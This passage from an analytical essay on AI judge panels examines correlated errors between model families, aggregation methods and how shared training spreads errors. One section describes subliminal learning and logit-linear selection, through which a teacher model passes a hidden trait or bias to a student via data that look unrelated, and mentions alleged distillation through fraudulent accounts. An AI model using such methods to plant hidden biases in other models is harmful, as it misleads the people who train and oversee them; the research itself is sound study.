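The lone judge, the only member of its family on the panel, is an exception. Discounting the other judges gives its own vote more weight, which brings its weights close to the best ones. If it ignored the others completely, it would have only its own vote to rely on. Similarity weighting therefore does the most harm to judges with many relatives on the panel.

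Discounting dissimilar judges reduces accuracy only modestly unless the discount is severe. If each judge's score is typically off by one point (one standard deviation), the equally weighted panel is off by 0.69 points and the best-weighted panel by 0.68. When a judge in the largest family combines the panel's scores, the result is off by 0.72 points if it gives outsiders half weight and by 0.82 if it ignores them. Based on the trials with labelled peers, an outsider might get roughly 42% of a family member's weight, which would leave this judge with 1.88 effective votes.

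Discussion can carry these weights into the panel's final verdict. If all nine judges give outsiders half weight and keep averaging under the DeGroot rule, they eventually agree. Each judge in the largest family has 12.1% of the influence on the outcome, and the lone judge has 8.6%. The agreed score is worth 2.06 effective votes, slightly fewer than a plain average of the first scores, so the discussion loses information even though every judge gives every other judge some weight.

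The example probably exaggerates the importance of family. With Kohli's correlations of about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, equal weights and the best weights both give 2.12 effective votes. A judge in the largest family gets 2.06 effective votes if it gives outsiders half weight and 1.82 if it ignores them. Because outsiders' errors correlate with the judge's almost as strongly as relatives' errors do, discounting outsiders loses fewer effective votes than in the example, and correcting for family adds almost none.

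Model family may also be a poor guide to which models err differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, instead compared how 38 models write. They measured how much better two models' responses to open-ended chat prompts compress together than separately, after correcting for length and the mix of characters. Responses that share more structure compress better together.

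They then chose panels of five models that were as dissimilar as possible by this measure, the opposite of similarity weighting. They compared these panels with others of similar ability on ten sets of questions with known answers. A panel gave an answer when at least three members agreed. The dissimilar panels gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for the others, and 72.4 correct answers, compared with 71.6. Choosing dissimilar models reduced wrong majorities by only about a tenth.

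### What better aggregation can recover

In the example, the best weights add only 0.08 effective votes. Kohli's tests of real aggregation methods also mostly showed little gain from reweighting. One method weights judges by their accuracy on labelled items. Another, published by Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. Across the four tasks, neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the actual panel and simulated independent voting. On MNLI, accuracy weights raised the result from 72.0% to 72.2%, while the Dawid-Skene method lowered it to 70.7%.

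Weights based on the correlations between judges, as in the example, gave less stable results. They closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench, raising accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1%, but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Small errors in the estimated correlations can greatly change such weights.

However, the 11% figure applies only to the methods Kohli tested, not to all weighting. Giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 41% on RewardBench and 33% on AlphaNLI. These percentages are somewhat optimistic because the same answers were used to pick the best judge and to measure its accuracy. Still, if one judge is clearly better than the rest, finding it can matter more than correcting for family. The example doesn't show this because it assumes that all judges are equally accurate.

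The Dawid-Skene method can fail because it assumes that judges' votes are independent given the correct verdict. Suppose two judges are copies of each other and are right 70% of the time, while a third, unrelated judge is right 80% of the time. The copies say an answer is correct, the third judge says it is wrong, and both verdicts were equally likely beforehand. Treating the votes as independent gives a 58% chance that the copies are right. Counting the copies as one vote lowers this to 37%, which reverses the verdict. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) shows a similar reversal with three judges, using a model that accounts for the dependence between their votes.

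The best evidence for more elaborate aggregation comes from Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Their method assumes that scores reflect both an answer's quality and other features, such as length, that sway several judges at once. It estimates these influences from the pattern of scores, without an answer key, and tries to keep only the part that reflects quality. They tested it with 11 to 20 small judges on 12 datasets.

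CARE's largest reported improvement is a 26.8% reduction in error compared with majority voting, on a set of rated chatbot answers. The average error was 0.85 points with majority voting, 0.69 with a plain average and 0.62 with CARE, so a plain average achieved much of that reduction. The gain was larger on a task that asked judges to choose the better of two summaries, where CARE was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best older method. Results also differed between CARE's two versions. On one set of human preferences, one version scored 69.5% and the other 54.3%, while majority voting scored 62.6%.

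Kohli argues that methods like CARE face the same limit as the others, but did not test them. Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is too pessimistic when the method can separate the judges' shared bias from quality. One version of CARE normally treats the strongest pattern shared by all the judges as quality, so it could preserve a shared mistake if that is the strongest pattern. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this assumption is doubtful.

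Reducing the overlap in judges' errors would help far more than reweighting their votes. Halving the average correlation in Kohli's panel, from 0.39 to about 0.20, would raise its effective votes from 2.2 to 3.5. Giving judges outside evidence can also remove errors that no weighting could fix. When Zhou and Lin gave their three judges a trusted reference text for each claim, the judges no longer unanimously accepted any false claim. With references from a basic search tool, the panel accepted fewer false claims than it did without references, but rejected more true ones.

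## Where shared training breaks the comparison with human groups

Most simulations of human groups start with random, unrelated opinions, so any pattern that appears must come from how the agents influence one another. But AI judges already share errors in the first round, so some of their agreement predates the discussion, and changing whom they trust won't undo it.

### Errors that exist before anyone speaks

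Weatherall and O'Connor simulated factions that formed from mistrust alone, but they accept that real factions may also have a common cause. They cite the cognitive scientist George Lakoff, who traces Americans' positions on issues such as taxation and gun control to two rival images of government, as a strict father or a nurturing parent. A common cause is the more obvious explanation for factions among AI judges, because developers train them on overlapping data.

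Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm picked a language model at random, used it to rank the same applicants, and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. This comparison overstates the effect of shared errors, because weak applicants should rank low on every list and some firms will have picked the same model. But no model had access to another's ranking, so none of the overlap in rejections came from discussion.

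A simple sum separates a judge's errors by how widely other judges share them:

score = truth + common error + family error + individual noise.

Suppose the correct score for an answer is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The common error is +0.20, perhaps because every judge misses the same bug. The family error is +0.10 in family A and −0.10 in family B. Each family has three judges, whose individual noise cancels out.

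| Who talks | Family A | Family B | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.54, 0.60, 0.66 | 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 | Common, family and individual |
| Each family separately | 0.60 | 0.40 | Common and family |
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 | Common |

Discussion within a family removes only the noise. Discussion across families also cancels the family errors, but only because the families are equally large and err in opposite directions. With six judges from A and three from B, a plain average would be 0.53. The common error remains in every case, because all the first scores lie above 0.30 and no weighted average of them can reach the truth.

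Full agreement moves family A closer to the truth and family B further from it. A discount that kept the families apart would have left B with the better score, but the panel had no way to identify the more accurate family.

The common error also has no effect on trust, because it cancels out when one judge subtracts another's score from its own, leaving only the differences in family error and noise. So a rule that bases trust on distance, such as a confidence bound, gives the same weights whether the common error is 0.20 or zero. Removing the common error requires evidence from outside the panel, such as a failed test, and judges that don't misread that evidence in the same way.

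The correlations that Kohli measured give a rough idea of how large each part is. If the three kinds of error vary independently from item to item, with variances C, F and N, then

correlation within a family = (C + F) / (C + F + N), and correlation across families = C / (C + F + N).

If errors correlate at 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, the common part would be 39% of the variance, the family part 5% and the individual part 56%. The family part would then be only about a ninth of the variance shared by two models from the same family. The estimate is crude because Kohli's verdicts were binary and some of the common part comes from items with doubtful labels.

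### How errors spread through training

Some of the errors that models share probably come from shared training data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, reviewed developers' published accounts of their training data. Versions of GPT, Llama, PaLM and Phi were all trained on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and several also used Wikipedia and collections of books. Accounts of models released after 2023 no longer give such details.

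Newer web pages also contain text written by language models, so a developer that collects them trains partly on its rivals' outputs. Vu and colleagues work out what happens when simple statistical models retrain on one another's data again and again. In the simplest case, each model estimates a single number and all the data sets are equally informative. Leaving out sampling noise, their equations reduce to

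new estimate = (1 − s) × estimate from the model's original data + s × average of all models' last estimates,

where s is the share of the training data that models generated. This has the same form as the Friedkin-Johnsen rule, with generations of training in place of rounds of discussion. With s = 0.5, families at 0.60 and 0.40 move to 0.55 and 0.45 and stay there. Their average is still 0.50, so the panel shows half as much disagreement with the same common error. Sampling noise makes this worse, because chance errors in the generated data enter every model at once.

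Vu and colleagues also trained three copies of a small language model, OPT-350m, each on a different set of science or mathematics questions, then retrained all three for 15 generations. When half of the data came from the models' own outputs, the copies improved at one another's subjects and ended up performing similarly. Mixing outputs can therefore spread knowledge as well as errors. The experiment measured performance on each subject, not whether the models made the same mistakes.

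Developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude and improve their own models. A Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes Chinese organisations using American models' output for training in increasingly sophisticated ways. Hsiao's *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (2026) reports that prominent American developers also now build products on Chinese open models. A panel with one American and one Chinese judge may therefore pair a model with another derived from it.

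Filtering the training data may not stop a trait from passing between models. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a student model acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to that trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an example in which researchers prompt a teacher to be obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. A student trained only on those numbers sometimes comes to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5 7B.

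The strength of the effect depends on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student trained by adjusting all its weights named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. A student trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adjusts only a very small add-on to the model, did so 87% of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* concludes that LoRA causes the effect. Feng and colleagues disagree, because other ways of restricting the student also strengthened the effect and adjusting all the weights also passed on the trait when they used far more data.

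Cloud and colleagues concluded that teacher and student must share a base model for subliminal learning to occur. Feng and colleagues found some transfer between different base models, but it was weak. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activations. Pushing a student in that direction most reliably helps it predict the teacher's numbers when the two are the same model. Subliminal learning is therefore more likely to cause errors shared within a model family than errors shared across rival families.

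Even with a shared base model, the student may not acquire exactly the teacher's trait. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also came to favour related animals, cities or colours, and their preference for these often increased more than their preference for the teacher's favourite.

These experiments mostly concern simple preferences, so they don't show that a blind spot in grading would spread the same way. A related technique, logit-linear selection, is closer to judging because the teacher doesn't write the training data. As Feng and colleagues describe it, researchers start with existing pairs of answers, one marked as preferred in each. They measure how much a biasing prompt shifts the teacher towards the preferred answer, keep the pairs with the largest shifts, and train a student on those. The student can then pick up the bias. AI judges play a similar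 role when developers use them to choose training data, although a judge's accidental bias would probably select pairs less sharply than a procedure designed to find those with the largest shifts.

### Lineage, copies, memory and updates

When trust depends on current opinions, it recovers as those opinions converge. A model's lineage is fixed, so a judge that discounts other families gives them just as little weight on the next essay, even if the families agreed on the last one. Lineage is similar to the fixed identities in Weatherall and O'Connor's model, which also divided agents on new questions. This makes lasting division more likely among AI judges, provided that they can tell which family a model belongs to and that the families' errors differ.

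Copies of one model push a panel towards agreement without adding much information. The individual noise in the sum above has two parts, a model's own lasting quirks and the variation between its runs. A panel of different models from one family can average out both, but a panel of copies averages out only the variation between runs, because the copies share the same quirks. If the errors of nine copies correlate at 0.9, the copies provide about as much information as 1.1 independent votes.

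Golub and Jackson's condition for a wise crowd, that no agent keeps much influence as the group grows, can also mislead here. If 60 of 100 equally weighted judges are copies of one model, each judge has 1% of the influence, but that model's quirks have 60% of it.

Copies can cause a split. Suppose three judges start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and follow the Hegselmann-Krause rule with a bound of 0.22. They agree on 0.40. With three copies of the lowest judge, they agree on 0.31. With six copies, the middle judge moves so far down in the first round that it is more than 0.22 from the highest judge, and the two stop influencing each other. The copies and the middle judge settle near 0.24, and the highest judge ends up alone at 0.50. A count of judges would give seven against one, although the seven are only two different models.

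Judges that start fresh on each item can't form factions through a shared history, the way Weatherall and O'Connor's agents do. But they also can't learn from being outvoted, so errors shared within a model family can recur on the next item.

If a system does store a history, what it records affects which other judges each judge will trust. Suppose judge A gives right-or-wrong verdicts and errs on 20% of items. A related model, B, also errs on 20%, and both are wrong on 15% of all items. An unrelated model, C, errs on only 10%, and both A and C are wrong on 4% of all items. A agrees with B on 90% of items and with C on 78%. A record of agreement therefore favours B, while a record of accuracy on items with known answers would favour C, the more accurate judge.

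A developer can also replace every judge in a family at once, whereas agents in the simulations by Kurahashi-Nakamura and colleagues switched opinions one by one, so a large camp could lose members and still survive. If an update changes family A's error from +0.10 to −0.10 in the example above, both families score the answer 0.40. The split disappears, but no judge has persuaded another, and the whole panel still overrates the answer by 0.10. An update can also suddenly create a split, or repair a blind spot in every judge of a family. Researchers would need to measure the panel's error correlations again after any update.

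### Whether model family is the right unit

A model's family is easy to look up, but it is harder to establish which earlier models it descends from. *LLM DNA* (2025) compares models by their behaviour and builds an evolutionary tree from the differences. The tree generally recovers known descent, such as the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. Researchers can therefore detect traces of a model's origins in its behaviour.

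*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) explains that PhyloLM, which compares models' outputs, produces a tree without a root and places every model at the end of a branch. The tree can't show which model derives from which. Another method, MoTHer, recovers the direction of descent, but it needs the models' weights, which developers of closed models don't release. A tree also gives each model a single parent, so it can't represent a model built on one developer's base and trained on another's outputs.

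Models from rival developers can be about as alike as models from the same developer. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. For each pair of models, they measured how much the top fifths of the rankings overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would produce. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival developers, scored 0.203. In a follow-up, three variants of GPT-5.6 had a median pairwise score of 0.204.

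Family matters somewhat, since the most similar pair, at 0.289, was two Gemini models. Age and size seem to matter as well. The median similarity was 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models and 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models, but the newer models were also more often large and closed, so the study couldn't separate these influences.

Tieman and Markou found that models that write alike tend to make similar errors. This link is largely specific to each pair of models, since it grew stronger when they removed each model's general tendencies. They also found little variety among their models, although these came from 20 providers. They suspect that developers' data, designs and training methods have converged, and that distillation may have contributed.

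Model family may still be the right unit for describing which models judges discount, because a judge can respond to a name. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, models responded to labels that the researchers had made up. To describe which judges make similar errors, it is better to compare pairs of specific model versions on the kind of work they will grade.

### People share schooling and media too

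Human panels share errors too. Ten doctors who learned from the same textbook may all repeat its mistake, and people who follow the same news may share a false belief before they meet. Shared training would set AI judges apart only if it made them more alike than people are, and few studies compare the two directly.

The best-known study of similarity among models did not compare them with people. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer each of 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, on a scale where randomly paired answers score 0.1 to 0.2. Answers to the same request from two different models averaged between 0.71 and 0.82, depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or synthetic text as possible causes, but they couldn't determine the cause because developers keep training details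 secret.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will look similar. Even pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The original study still showed some convergence compared with these pairs, since its own pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried to collect human answers, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

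In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people what quantity would be reasonable in 25 legal situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home. They list the typical distance from the median answer for 22 of the questions. By that measure, the models varied less than people on 13 questions, equally on four and more on five.

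One of those questions was what share of its profits a car manufacturer should spend on additional safety features. The median answer was 15% among people and 5% among models, and the models' answers varied less. A panel of these models would agree closely on a figure far below what people consider reasonable. But the models differed among themselves far more than people did on how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal.

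Nakayashiki and Watanabe compared their models with readers who had highlighted the same documents for their own purposes. Two readers' choices overlapped by 0.040 beyond chance, while the median for pairs of models was 0.093. Pairs of small models scored 0.041, about the same as people. Part of the gap may come from the study's design, because all the models followed one instruction and the readers had none. The researchers also shortened readers' long sets of highlights at random, but kept each model's top choices. When they treated the highlights from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 the same way as the readers', the overlap between those two models fell from 0.203 to 0.122, still about three times the human figure.

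These studies compare choices and opinions on questions without a correct answer. Kohli's comparison comes closest to measuring shared errors. It found more independent votes among people than among models, but it scored both against the majority human answer.

The evidence suggests that capable models from rival developers usually resemble one another more than people do. This is a difference of degree, and its size varies with the task and the method of measurement. Small models may not show it. Models can also be exact copies of one another, and one update can change a whole family of models at once. These are differences in kind, because human groups have nothing like them.
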